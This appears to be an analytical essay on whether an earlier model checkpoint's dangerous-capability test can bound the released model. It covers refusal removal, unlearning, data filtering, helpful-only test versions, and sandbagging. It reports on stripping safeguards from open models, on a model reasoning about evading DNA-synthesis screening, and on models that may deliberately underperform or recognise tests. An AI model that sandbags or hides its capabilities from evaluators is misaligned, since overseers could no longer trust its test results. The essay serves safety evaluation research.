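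Further training can also reverse a loss. In the *CapTrack* experiments, the Llama models' 13.5% loss in instruction following shrank to 1.7% when preference tuning came after supervised fine-tuning. The coverage of their answers went from 14.1% below the starting model to 4.8% above it. A developer that tests a checkpoint between the two stages would be measuring the model at a low point, and the next stage of ordinary training might undo much of the loss before release.

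A model that recovers a skill after retraining may have had it all along, or may have learned it from scratch. Thede and colleagues used a mixture of 126,000 preference examples, which is enough to teach a model a lot. A better test would retrain the model on a small part of what it lost and see whether the rest returns. Suppose a model used to answer 60 out of 100 questions about a laboratory method and now answers 20 of those 60. The developer retrains it on 10 of the 40 it lost. If it then answers 25 of the other 30, it almost certainly still had the knowledge. If it answers none of them, the retraining probably taught it only those 10 answers. Running the same retraining on a checkpoint from before the model first learned the method would show how much of the recovery is new learning.

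### What each pattern does to an earlier bound

In the worked example, allowances totalling 0.12 for the elicitation gap and luck put A's capability at 0.42 at most, leaving just under 0.08 for growth.

If later training really destroys some of the relevant skill, B's capability is below A's and the bound holds with a margin. A developer can't assume this will happen, because none of the studies of forgetting offers a reliable way to predict which skills will decline.

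If checkpoint B scores lower than checkpoint A only because it can no longer readily use a skill it still has, A's upper bound of 0.42 should still apply to B. Suppose A scored 0.30 and B scores 0.25. Applying the same two allowances to B's score gives a new upper bound of 0.37. But if the whole drop came from lost access to the skill, B's elicitation gap is 0.05 wider than A's, and brief retraining could raise B's score above 0.37. The developer should keep the 0.42 bound unless it has tried to recover the skill and failed.

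When a model becomes able to solve some problems during post-training but loses the ability to solve others, a developer that relies on checkpoint A's inability to do one critical step needs to test that step at several checkpoints. If any of them can do it, the developer needs to treat the step as achievable.

A late gain of more than 0.08 breaks the bound, and π0 gained about four times that much on some dangerous tasks from harmless practice alone. A low early score doesn't rule out such a gain, since π0 started at or near zero. But π0 also improved at the harmless tasks over the same period, and these are usually much easier to test. If B is clearly better than A at ordinary laboratory planning or routine debugging, the developer has good reason to stop relying on the week-1 result, even before anyone repeats the dangerous tasks.

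## Does safety training remove dangerous capabilities or hide them?

In the week-1 example, the developer gave the model a last round of safety training before release. If that training destroyed some of the dangerous skill, B is less capable than it would otherwise have been. If it only taught B to refuse, anyone who can get past the refusals can still use the skill.

We can tell whether safety training removed a capability or hid it by measuring how much further training restores it. Suppose a model that has never learned a laboratory method needs 10 million tokens of training to learn it. If a safety-trained model needs about as many before it can answer questions on the method again, the safety training removed the capability, but if it needs only 10,000, the safety training hid it. Real cases can fall in between, because safety training may remove some facts and hide others.

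### What a refusing model's score can bound

Suppose a checkpoint could correctly answer 60 out of 100 dangerous questions but refuses 90% of them, so it gets about 6 right. Its score of 0.06 measures behaviour, and is a fair estimate of what people get from it by asking plainly. Its capability is still at least 0.60, and the difference of 0.54 is part of the elicitation gap.

Refusals can even make a rise in capability look like a fall. If a later checkpoint could answer 80% of the questions, up from 60%, but refused 95% of them, its score would be 0.04, down from the earlier checkpoint's 0.06.

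Commercial models show a similar split between knowledge and refusal. Across 41 months of releases, Jin and colleagues found that hazardous knowledge rose within every model family they tested, while resistance to attempts to extract harmful help changed differently from family to family. Some of that resistance came from filters in the surrounding service, which silently blocked exchanges at rates of up to 78.6%. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without those filters.

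### The safety gap in open models

Researchers can remove the refusals from open-weight models and measure the capabilities that remain. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) did this for Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. It defines the safety gap as the difference in a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" with and without its safeguards.

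They knew of no test that pairs realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and publishing one could be dangerous, so they multiplied two simpler measures. The first is accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge related to weapons and hacking. Its questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them, and the software records whichever option the model rates most probable, so it gets an answer even from a model that would have refused. The second is the share of openly dangerous requests the model complies with. A model with 85% accuracy would score 0.04 if it complied with 5% of those requests and 0.81 if it complied with 95%.

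Accuracy on biology rose from around 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards did not significantly change it. Removing them did raise compliance, from typically under 5% to as much as 95%. Most of the original models therefore scored below 0.05 regardless of size, while the scores of the models without safeguards rose with size. The Qwen models followed the same pattern.

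The flat scores are worrying for anyone comparing checkpoints, because a developer that tested only the refusing versions would have seen almost no increase in score between a model with 1 billion weights and one with 405 billion.

Dombrowski and colleagues caution that their measure is only a proxy. If models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones in WMDP, the product overstates the danger. Models can also score well on the benchmark without knowing the material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, so the smallest Llama model's 55% may reflect very little knowledge of biology. These problems don't affect the main comparison much, because accuracy on the same questions was nearly the same before and after the safeguards were removed.

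### Results from before and after safety measures

A developer can avoid mistaking refusal for inability by publishing results for both versions. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that it should, because each combination of results calls for a different response:

| | Finished model refuses reliably | Finished model often complies |
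|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found before safety measures | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | May be safe to release, but refusals need work before a more capable model arrives |
| Dangerous capability found before safety measures | May be safe behind a controlled service, if the developer protects the weights | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

They illustrated this with four models from 2024. On chemistry questions from WMDP, o1 and GPT-4o scored 70% to 75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. On more openly dangerous versions of the questions, GPT-4o complied half the time and the other three 10% to 15% of the time. o1 therefore looks like GPT-4o on knowledge scores alone but like Gemini on refusal rates alone. The refusal rates are rough because they come from 39 requests, so a compliance rate of 10% to 15% represents only four to six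 requests.

Bowen and colleagues surveyed developers' reports in early 2025 and found that few included dangerous-capability results for both a low-refusal version of a model and the finished model. OpenAI had reported both for o1. Anthropic reported results only for low-refusal versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models, and Google reported them only for the finished Gemini 1.5 models.

Bowen and colleagues argue that the finished model's refusal rate matters even if the version without safeguards can't help build a weapon, because it shows whether the safeguards would protect a more capable successor. Without this reason, the refusal rate may seem irrelevant, since a safety case needs only one sound argument. Their argument is especially strong when the tested checkpoint is not the released one, because the released model may be that more capable successor.

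Publishing both results for both checkpoints would be better still. Suppose A scores 0.40 before safety measures and 0.10 after them, while B scores 0.55 and 0.05. B looks safer after the safety measures, but the scores from before them show that capability rose by 0.15 from A to B. This comparison assumes that the version without safeguards is at least as capable as the finished one. Bowen and colleagues make that part of their definition, but a real helpful-only version may be less capable than the finished one.

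### Dangerous concepts inside models that refuse

Another approach is to examine the model's internal activations while it refuses. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of checkpoints from small Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights. One checkpoint in each pair went straight to safety training. They first trained the other on 1,000 examples of complying with harmful requests, then gave it the same safety training. Afterwards, both almost never complied with the harmful requests in a standard benchmark.

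The researchers used a method that translates activations partway through the network into the words they point towards most strongly. They took the top 20 words at several positions in each answer and had a language model count those that named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it. In one case, a checkpoint refused a request while "phishing" was among its top 20 words.

At all three sizes, the checkpoints with the harmful history had more of these words on average. The largest average difference was 0.106 words per list of 20, or about one extra dangerous word in every nine or ten lists. When the team gave both checkpoints in a pair the same further harmful training, the one with the harmful history also became compliant faster at first.

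This is good evidence that two checkpoints with the same refusal rate can differ internally, and that the difference can affect what later training does to them. It doesn't show that either checkpoint could run a phishing campaign, because a model has to represent the idea of phishing to recognise a request for it and refuse. The team tried to separate recognising a danger from having the means to cause it, but its human check covered only whether the words were relevant. The measured difference also depends on how the activations are translated. In one comparison on the smallest model, a simpler method found no difference.

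Finding little knowledge with a probe is no more conclusive. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that simple probes of some models' activations found little of the knowledge that earlier training had tried to remove, although the right prompts could still extract it. A developer therefore can't use such a result as an upper bound on capability.

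### Unlearning

Unlearning, unlike refusal training, is meant to erase knowledge. It makes a trained model perform badly on chosen material while aiming to preserve everything else. Some methods push the model's predictions away from the material, and others disrupt the activations that the material produces. According to *K-Bench* (2026), researchers using methods that change the weights generally treat a model's answers to a set of questions as sufficient evidence of what it still knows.

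Deeb and Roger set a much stricter standard. Their example is the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If a developer has really removed the answer, the model's weights should not depend on which year is correct, apart from the usual randomness of training. In symbols, if Y is the correct answer, θ the weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights afterwards, removal means

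I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger used the kind of partial retraining described earlier. They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. They chose facts, such as the years of different historical events, where knowing one gives almost no help in guessing another.

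Retraining largely brought back even the answers it didn't teach. Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods, mainly on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, and kept the loss of accuracy on other material to 5% or less. On facts from pretraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after both had the same retraining. In one experiment, they made the unlearning so strong that the model's other knowledge collapsed, but the targeted facts were still recoverable.

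The result was different for invented birthdays, which the team had taught the model by fine-tuning shortly before the unlearning. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was under 35%. Guessing alone would give at least 25%, since each question had four options, so the model had recovered little or nothing. Unlearning may therefore work better on what a model learned between checkpoints A and B than on what it learned in pretraining. However, that is a guess from a single set of fine-tuned facts, and Deeb and Roger warn that tests on such facts can make unlearning look more robust than it is.

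Even if retraining on some of the facts brought back none of the others, that would not prove the method had removed them, because it might have hidden each fact in a separate part of the model. The test also works poorly for skills such as coding, because practising one part of a skill teaches some of the other parts.

### Filtering the pretraining data

A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter discarded 8.42% of the pretraining documents, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

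They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biothreat-related text. The filtered models were substantially resistant to this for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards added in post-training had generally failed within a few hundred steps. They also fine-tuned their models on harmless encyclopedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material, but did not change the filtered models' biothreat scores.

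Filtering pretraining data comes much closer to removing dangerous capabilities than refusal training has. It also helps when applying results from checkpoint A to checkpoint B, because both lack the filtered knowledge if they descend from the same filtered base model. This benefit lasts only if the developer also filters the data for every later stage, since a few weeks of post-training on biology papers could give B knowledge that A lacks.

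Filtering restricts what a model knows more than what it can do with information from elsewhere. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant passage in the prompt, their filtered models answered biothreat questions well. None of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. If the developer tests A without a search tool and releases B with one, much of the protection may disappear. The study's models were small and weak by commercial standards, and the team used multiple-choice questions to test harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

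It also matters what a developer filtered. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety filtering of the pretraining data for a model called Beam, but the categories it names are sexual content and personal data, and it leaves filtering for individual harms to future work. Removing whole documents can also throw away a lot of good text, because unwanted passages often appear inside otherwise harmless documents (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026).

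### What the cost of relearning can prove

Deeb and Roger point out that researchers seldom have a reliable figure for how much training a model would need to learn a skill from scratch, which makes it hard to interpret how quickly a model relearns one. Without that figure, researchers can't tell whether recovering a skill after 500 steps is fast or slow. Models trained on data filtered to exclude the skill can provide the missing comparison.

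*DETER* (2026) compared filtering with suppression, which trains a model against the unwanted material during pretraining. It used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in, in models with up to about 1 billion weights. At the largest size, the filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens of medical text to match the loss of a model trained on unfiltered data, while the suppressed model needed 2.09 million. The filtered model caught up quickly even though it had seen far less medical text in pretraining, so fast recovery alone doesn't show that a model still had the knowledge. General reading ability may let a model learn a new subject from little text.

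Slow recovery is also ambiguous evidence that a capability was removed. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the models from *Deep Ignorance* after rewriting their weights in equivalent forms, which leave a model's answers unchanged but affect how fast it learns. In one form, the filtered model learned its retraining questions about as well as the ordinary model, reaching 69.3% accuracy against 68.9%. In another, the ordinary model learned more slowly than the filtered model with its original weights. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance to tampering once researchers account for the form of the weights.

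The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The retraining lasted only 293 steps, while O'Brien and colleagues used 10,000. The rewritten filtered model also still scored lower on questions outside the retraining set, 54.0% against 60.0%. The experiment does show that slow relearning can come from the form of the weights as well as from missing knowledge.

Rosati and colleagues also use a model with a single weight to show how information and behaviour can come apart. The weight starts at zero and is also the model's output. The model trains once on a secret answer, either +1 or −1, and then n times on the harmless answer 0. If each update closes a fraction η of the distance to the target, the weight ends at

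η(1 − η)ⁿ × (secret answer)

With η = 0.1 and n = 50, that is about +0.0005 or −0.0005. The output is almost zero, but its sign still reveals the secret, so by Deeb and Roger's standard, later training has removed nothing. Yet retraining the model to output the secret takes almost as long as starting from a weight of exactly zero, so the capability is gone if judged by retraining time. Rosati and colleagues also construct the opposite case, in which the released model contains no information about the answers but a single training step restores its performance.

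For an upper bound on capability, the effort needed to restore a skill is the better standard, because a person who wants the skill cares how hard it is to get, not whether the model once had it. A developer should therefore try several ways of restoring the skill and base the bound on the easiest, since a determined person could look for the easiest way too.

### When safety training lowers real ability

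There is some evidence that safety training can also make a model worse at dangerous tasks. When it does, an earlier checkpoint's result is a conservative bound. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking impaired their models' ability to answer biothreat questions even when the prompt contained the answer. They rejected another method partly because earlier studies had found that it made models less fluent and damaged unrelated skills. The retraining that changed Snowdon's values may similarly have made it somewhat worse at legal work.

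The developer still has to allow for everything else that happened between A and B. In the week-1 example, B also had several weeks of reinforcement learning. If that added 0.15 to the worked example's limit of 0.42 for A, while safety training removed 0.05, B could reach 0.52, above the threshold of 0.50. Any loss of capability from safety training also matters only if it affects the dangerous skill. Deeb and Roger's strongest unlearning severely damaged the model's other knowledge but left the targeted facts recoverable, so a general decline in quality is poor evidence that a model has become less dangerous.

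The loss of capability also has to last. Circuit breaking reduced what the models could do with a passage provided in the prompt, but ordinary fine-tuning soon reversed its effects on their biothreat scores. Before counting safety training as a reduction in capability, a developer should retrain A and B in the same way on related material, using several methods, and check that B still does worse.

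## Is a helpful-only version at least as capable as the released model?

Developers often try to avoid refusals by testing a helpful-only version. Safety training doesn't teach a model any virology, so a version without that training should know just as much and be willing to share it. Its score should be an upper bound on what anyone could get out of the released model, including a user who found a way past every refusal. If safety training also damages some abilities, as it sometimes does, the bound has more margin.

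This argument deals only with the elicitation gap. It assumes that the two versions are otherwise equally capable, and a higher score for the helpful-only version doesn't prove that they are. Suppose the released model could complete 55 of 100 dangerous tasks but refuses 40% of them, so it scores 33. A helpful-only version that could complete 50 and refuses none scores 50. The helpful-only version looks much more dangerous but is less capable, so its score is not an upper bound on what the released model could do.

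Let A be the helpful-only version and B the released model, with identical training up to the point where they branch. If B then gains m in capability, A gains h, and removing the safety training costs A an amount d, then

C_B − C_A = m − h + d

A is at least as capable as B only if h is at least m + d. Teaching a model to comply isn't meant to teach it anything else, so h is often close to zero. Either a gain by B after the branch (m) or damage to A (d) is then enough to make the bound fail. Any refusals that remain in A are part of its elicitation gap, so they need a separate allowance.

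### Which version took which test

Anthropic published its tests of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and its tests of the successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, in September. For both models, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for tests where it expected refusals to lower the score, and the final version for the rest.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming and uplift trials | Earlier helpful-only version | Earlier helpful-only version, for several scores |
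| Automated tests on known biological weapons (CB-1) | Earlier helpful-only version | Earlier helpful-only version, for several scores |
| Automated tests on novel biological design (CB-2) | Final version | Final version |
| Team exercise in plant biology | Final version | Not stated separately; participants in human-run tests "generally" used the helpful-only version |
| Automated cyber tests | Final version | Final version |

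(A summary in the Mythos 5.1 report puts all of these tests on the final snapshot, which conflicts with the more detailed account a few pages later.)

In a footnote on Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not directly compared the helpful-only version with the final one, but expected their risk-relevant capabilities to be "broadly similar". This expectation matters a lot because Anthropic placed Mythos 5 near the border of CB-2 and called its conclusion that the model fell short much less clear than for earlier models. The conclusion that Claude Opus 5 is below CB-2 also depends on it, since part of that argument was that Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5.

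Two of the three findings that Anthropic listed as its best evidence for CB-2 capability came from the final version. One was a test of predicting which altered virus shells would assemble correctly. The other was the plant-biology exercise, in which biologists paired with experts in using language models had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one.

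The evidence that Mythos 5 fell short relied more on the helpful-only version. Anthropic considered it disqualifying that the model rarely came up with new ideas and had poor strategic judgement. It saw the lack of new ideas in the red-teaming, the uplift trials and the plant-biology exercise, but only the plant-biology exercise used the final version. In the main biological uplift trial, five teams of three used the helpful-only version to plan a catastrophic attack. Every plan still had critical gaps, some of which a somewhat better model might have closed.

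### Gains after the branch

Anthropic called both earlier helpful-only snapshots representative, but there is a hint that the final version of Mythos 5.1 may have been stronger.

Biology red-teamers who had worked with both models rated the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 equal to or below Mythos 5. One chemistry expert rated the helpful-only version's help 0 out of 4. But Anthropic ran the automated tests of biological design on the final version, and those results contributed to its overall finding that Mythos 5.1 was modestly more capable than Mythos 5.

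The final version may have learned something that the red-teamers' snapshot had not. Or Mythos 5.1 may have improved at well-defined problems but not at open-ended ones, in which case the red-teamers would have found the final version disappointing too. Scores from both versions on the same test would help distinguish these explanations.

The plant-biology exercise is similarly hard to interpret. When Anthropic repeated it with Mythos 5.1, the specialist teams did slightly better than the others. With only five teams, this could easily be chance. But if the teams used the helpful-only version the second time, the change of version could also have contributed.

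### Refusals that survive

A helpful-only version may still perform below its full ability. Anthropic checked for this in Mythos 5 by having an earlier model grade 2,440 test transcripts for signs of refusal, deliberate error or low effort. The helpful-only version had produced 1,700 of them, all in the automated CB-1 tests. A researcher then read the nine transcripts that scored above a low cut-off.

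In six of the nine, the helpful-only version considered refusing in its written reasoning, then made a serious attempt. In two others, the task was to design DNA fragments that would get past the safety screening at companies that make DNA to order, and the model reasoned that it shouldn't try too hard to evade the screening. In the ninth, which was harmless, the model chose not to exploit a loophole in a test of program speed.

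Anthropic gave three reasons why this hesitation had probably had little effect on its conclusions. The first was that it didn't seem to lead to refusals or clearly worse work. Even if hesitation had turned a success into a failure in all eight of the 1,700 transcripts where it appeared, the overall success rate would have dropped by less than half a percentage point.

The effect on a single test could be larger, however. In the DNA-screening test, where Mythos 5 produced workable designs for only 2 of 10 pathogens, Anthropic saw further examples of the model debating whether to refuse. No safeguard depended on that result, since Anthropic was already treating the model as having reached CB-1. More importantly, the transcripts came from automated tests that Anthropic didn't consider critical to its decisions, so the check couldn't show how often the model held back in the red-teaming or the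 uplift trials.

Anthropic's second reason is less convincing. It was that the helpful-only version usually pointed out the limitations of its own work, so experts would notice any hesitation and overcome it. But the red-teamers complained that the model's plans were over-optimistic and that they repeatedly had to force it to revise them. Even an expert who can push back on weaknesses in a plan has no way to notice a better idea that the model never mentioned.

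The third reason was that several of the most important tests, including the plant-biology exercise, involved harmless tasks that gave the model little reason to refuse. This is true, but Anthropic ran those tests on the final version, so they make the assessment depend less on the helpful-only results without making those results more reliable. Leftover refusals probably had a small effect on the Mythos 5 assessment, and the missing later training is a bigger worry.

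### Why safety training can persist

An experiment on small open models suggests one reason for the leftover hesitation. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four models with 7 to 14 billion weights, first for safety and then for helpfulness. The experiment used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a model works with simulated tools, such as a hospital's records system. Other models graded each attempt separately for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3.

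Plaut measured how much of the safety training survived the second stage as

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

If a model scored 2.50 for safety after safety training only, 1.00 after helpfulness training only, and 2.26 after safety training followed by helpfulness training, the persistence would be (2.26 − 1.00)/(2.50 − 1.00), or 84%. Persistence also averaged 84% in his experiments. When he trained for helpfulness first, the later safety training removed almost all of the gain in helpfulness.

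The comparison with Mythos 5 is loose. In ToolEmu, safety mostly means taking care with legitimate requests, such as asking for the correct dose before changing a prescription. Plaut also rewarded helpfulness without specifically penalising caution, whereas a developer making a helpful-only version trains directly against refusals. Earlier studies of chat models found that further training easily removes refusals. Plaut used only one training method and one benchmark, and he could not rule out that his helpfulness training was ineffective. Still, the experiment shows that later training towards a different goal can preserve much of a model's earlier caution.

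Anthropic ran about 1,450 automated investigations on each of the helpful-only and released versions of Mythos 5 and found few significant differences in safety-related behaviour. One of the largest was that the helpful-only version's actions matched its stated views less well. It would write that an AI shouldn't help with a harmful request, and then help. Its training had apparently changed what it did more than what it said. The comparison covered behaviour, so it can't show whether the two versions are equally capable.

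It is also harder to spot a model withholding help when it doesn't openly refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a newer kind of safety training from OpenAI, which teaches a model to give whatever help it safely can, along with cautions and safer alternatives. If some of this behavior remains in a helpful-only version, the model may give partial answers that score badly but don't show up in a count of outright refusals.

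### Missing refinements for long tasks

The red-teamers who used the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 found mistakes that would matter a great deal in a long project. Some quantities were wrong by a factor of ten, and some yields and doses were guesses. Until someone challenged it, the model also reassured users that practical obstacles weren't a problem. Anthropic wrote that such problems might be "more pronounced" in the helpful-only version than in the final one.

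Late post-training could plausibly cause such a difference. In the Llama models that Thede and colleagues trained, one post-training stage repaired most of the damage that an earlier stage had done to instruction following. A helpful-only version that branched off between those stages would miss the repair.

Anthropic responded to its own concern by saying that similar weaknesses were easy to see in the final Mythos 5.1. It judged that the red-teaming results were still relevant, reduced its confidence modestly, and said it was working to close the gap in future tests. This was candid, but finding the same kinds of mistakes in both versions doesn't show that both make them equally often. If the helpful-only version makes a tenfold error in 50% of its plans and the final version does so in 5%, both have the weakness, but only the final version might be good enough to stand in for a specialist.

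The lack of new ideas probably carries over better. Anthropic saw it in the plant-biology exercise with the final Mythos 5, and found that it remained with Mythos 5.1 even after persistent effort. Better prompting and software partly fixed some of the other problems, and a well-funded team could make the same improvements.

### Damage from removing safety training

Training refusals away to make a helpful-only version might damage a model's other skills. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI removed refusals from gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it planned to publish. The company added a short stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded answers complying with unsafe requests. After mild tuning of the training settings, the model's refusal rate on those requests was near 0%, and it kept its performance on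 benchmarks such as GPQA, a science test.

So removing refusals need not lower a model's scores much, at least on exam questions. Dombrowski and colleagues likewise found stable knowledge scores in open models, but they note that those models had fairly simple safeguards, and that they don't know how their results would change for safeguards designed to resist removal.

Damage can also appear as occasional strange behaviour. Anthropic examined 500 transcripts from the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 and found one in which the model wrote a malformed tool command and then produced nonsense. Failures this rare hardly affect an average score, but they would matter more in a task with hundreds of steps if each step carried a similar risk. Anthropic didn't show that removing the safety training caused the failure.

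A developer could avoid this kind of damage by running post-training twice, once with the safety material and once without it. Plaut's results partly support this approach, because models trained only for helpfulness were more helpful than those trained first for safety and then for helpfulness. But a second run is expensive, and it has to include all of the first run's late improvements.

### Training the test version for maximum capability

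Developers can also make the test version stronger on purpose, which in the earlier equation means raising h until it exceeds m + d. This seems to be less common than testing a helpful-only version. For instance, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) has an entry for a developer that tested a helpful-only model but didn't mention fine-tuning it for particular dangerous tasks.

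Wallace and colleagues did both with gpt-oss. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could do a lot of further training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. For biology, they used reinforcement learning to train the model to answer a mix of public and internal questions using a web browser. They also had another OpenAI model, o3, plant errors in laboratory protocols, then trained gpt-oss to find them.

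The released and further-trained versions differed most on a set of long written questions about making biological weapons. The released model scored 0.0 because it refused to answer, while the further-trained version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. The improvement came partly from removing refusals and partly from new skill. On tests of debugging protocols, where the released model seldom refused, the further-trained version still fell short of the experts, even after training on that skill.

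In the hacking tests, by contrast, the released gpt-oss never refused, so refusals did not lower its score. The team trained it on 264 hacking challenges, and its performance on professional-level ones rose only slightly, within the margin of error. Neither version solved any of the simulated networks without hints. Other methods, such as choosing the best of several possible next steps, added no more than four percentage points.

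Most of the failures had little to do with hacking. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too soon on promising approaches. Later general training might improve these habits. A developer could therefore train an early checkpoint extensively on hacking challenges and still underestimate a released model that had become better at long tasks in general.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training sets were fairly small, their software was simple, and they didn't restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. They also worked from a near-final checkpoint, which they described as having similar capabilities to the final one. Still, their method gives a much better estimate of maximum capability than removing refusals alone, because it also aims to improve the model in the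 domain being evaluated.

### What would make the bound sound

The developer should make the helpful-only version from the release candidate, or put both branches through the same late stages of training. This removes most of m. If a slow human trial has to use an earlier version, the developer needs to add an allowance for later changes to the model.

Developers should also run both versions on the same harmless tests. Anthropic could have done this for Mythos 5 with its RNA task, which doesn't provoke refusals. The final version had eight attempts with a budget of two hours each, so eight more with the helpful-only version would have taken at most 16 hours of model time. The comparison should include long projects, where a helpful-only version is most likely to be weaker. If the final version does better, the developer can't treat the helpful-only score as an upper bound without adding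 an allowance for the difference.

Next, the developer should count refusals, including partial answers and signs of low effort. If the helpful-only version completes 40 of 100 tasks and holds back on 5 others, the cautious estimate is 45, which counts all 5 as successes. A low refusal count can also show that a helpful-only version isn't needed. Wallace and colleagues used the ordinary o3 for their cyber comparisons because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

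The developer should run the dangerous tests on both versions where it can, and use the higher score on each. The helpful-only version will usually score higher on a short test that provokes refusals, and the released model may score higher on a long harmless one. But on a task that is both long and dangerous, both scores may understate the released model's capability. Suppose the released model would succeed 60% of the time if it never refused, but it refuses 90% of the time. The helpful-only version never refuses, but succeeds only 45% of the time because it loses track of the plan. The higher score is then 45%, which is 15 percentage points too low. If the released model does 15 points better on a harmless project of similar length and difficulty, the developer should add that difference to the helpful-only score before comparing it with the threshold.

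## Can a checkpoint score low because it holds back?

A model whose refusals have been removed might still sandbag (deliberately underperform). To do this only during tests, it would usually need some evaluation awareness, meaning recognition that it is being tested. But a model can recognize a test and still try its hardest, so evidence of awareness doesn't show that it is sandbagging.

Anthropic says a model might underperform to avoid the scrutiny or extra safeguards that a high score would bring. A training mistake could also cause a model to underperform. Some helpful-only versions are produced by training against refusals. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that this training may remove only open refusals and leave a model that complies but underperforms.

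In the earlier equation, points lost to sandbagging are part of the elicitation gap, so they can hide growth in capability just as refusals can. If later training raised B's capability to the threshold of 0.50 but B also began to hold back, it might score 0.30, the same as A. If A is holding back instead, the bound fails because an allowance of 0.07, chosen to account for clumsy prompts, won't cover a model that deliberately scores 0.20 below its capability.

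### Evaluation awareness across training

There is evidence that evaluation awareness changes during training. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose during an experimental reinforcement-learning run. Anthropic compared internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at several points in post-training and found that evaluation awareness increased greatly on tests of the model's alignment. The same analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 showed no particularly concerning pattern.

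Open models allow a closer look at each stage. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tested Olmo 3 checkpoints on 1,000 prompts from MASK, a test of honesty, and collected three answers to each prompt. Another model graded every answer from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to the test). The table shows the share of answers that scored above 0.

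| Training stage | Olmo 3, 7 billion weights | Olmo 3, 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After preference tuning | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Finished reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The rate rose at every stage in the larger model, but rose, fell and rose again in the smaller one. Nearly all of these answers got a 1, for weak or ambiguous signs. The share with a 3 was lower in the finished 32-billion-weight model (0.13%) than in its base model (0.40%), though these are only about four and twelve answers. The results show that models comment on tests more after post-training, but not whether they perform worse as a result.

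A model's outputs are also a poor guide to what it represents internally. Heidari and colleagues built a simple probe from the difference in activations between prompts that mention a real user and prompts that mention an AI evaluator. At its best layer, the probe separated test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance in all six models they studied, though it may partly have detected differences in style and subject. In the Olmo models, the probe already worked to some extent on the base model, improved after supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the same.

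But the probe's reading of a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test in its answer, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model. A developer could therefore count the same number of remarks about testing at two checkpoints and still miss a change in what the models recognise.

The UK AI Security Institute saw a similar gap in a pre-release checkpoint of Claude Opus 5. According to Anthropic, when the institute showed the model real deployment data paired with synthetic copies, it told them apart correctly 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.7. Yet in a test of whether it would sabotage safety research, Opus 5 said unprompted that it might be in a test in only 9.8% of cases. The institute attributed the low rate mainly to its more realistic test environments. It also warned that a model may be able to act on its awareness of being tested without mentioning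 it.

Awareness of being tested matters for a bound on dangerous capability only if it lowers the score. Anthropic tested this more directly in Opus 4.6 by suppressing internal representations linked to being in a test and, separately, those linked to refusal. It then gave the model two sets of biology questions, about laboratory protocols and molecular cloning. Neither kind of suppression changed the scores significantly. If the model had been holding back because it recognised a test, suppressing the test-related representations should have raised its scores.

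This is fairly good evidence about those questions. The method can affect behaviour, since suppressing one of the representations made Opus 4.6 more willing to cooperate with misuse in other tests. However, the suppression was incomplete. In a blackmail scenario where Anthropic also measured unspoken awareness, the rate of that awareness fell substantially but remained fairly high. The biology questions were also not among the dangerous-capability tests that Anthropic's policy requires, where a model would have more reason to hold back.

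### Anthropic's checks on Opus 4.6 and Opus 5

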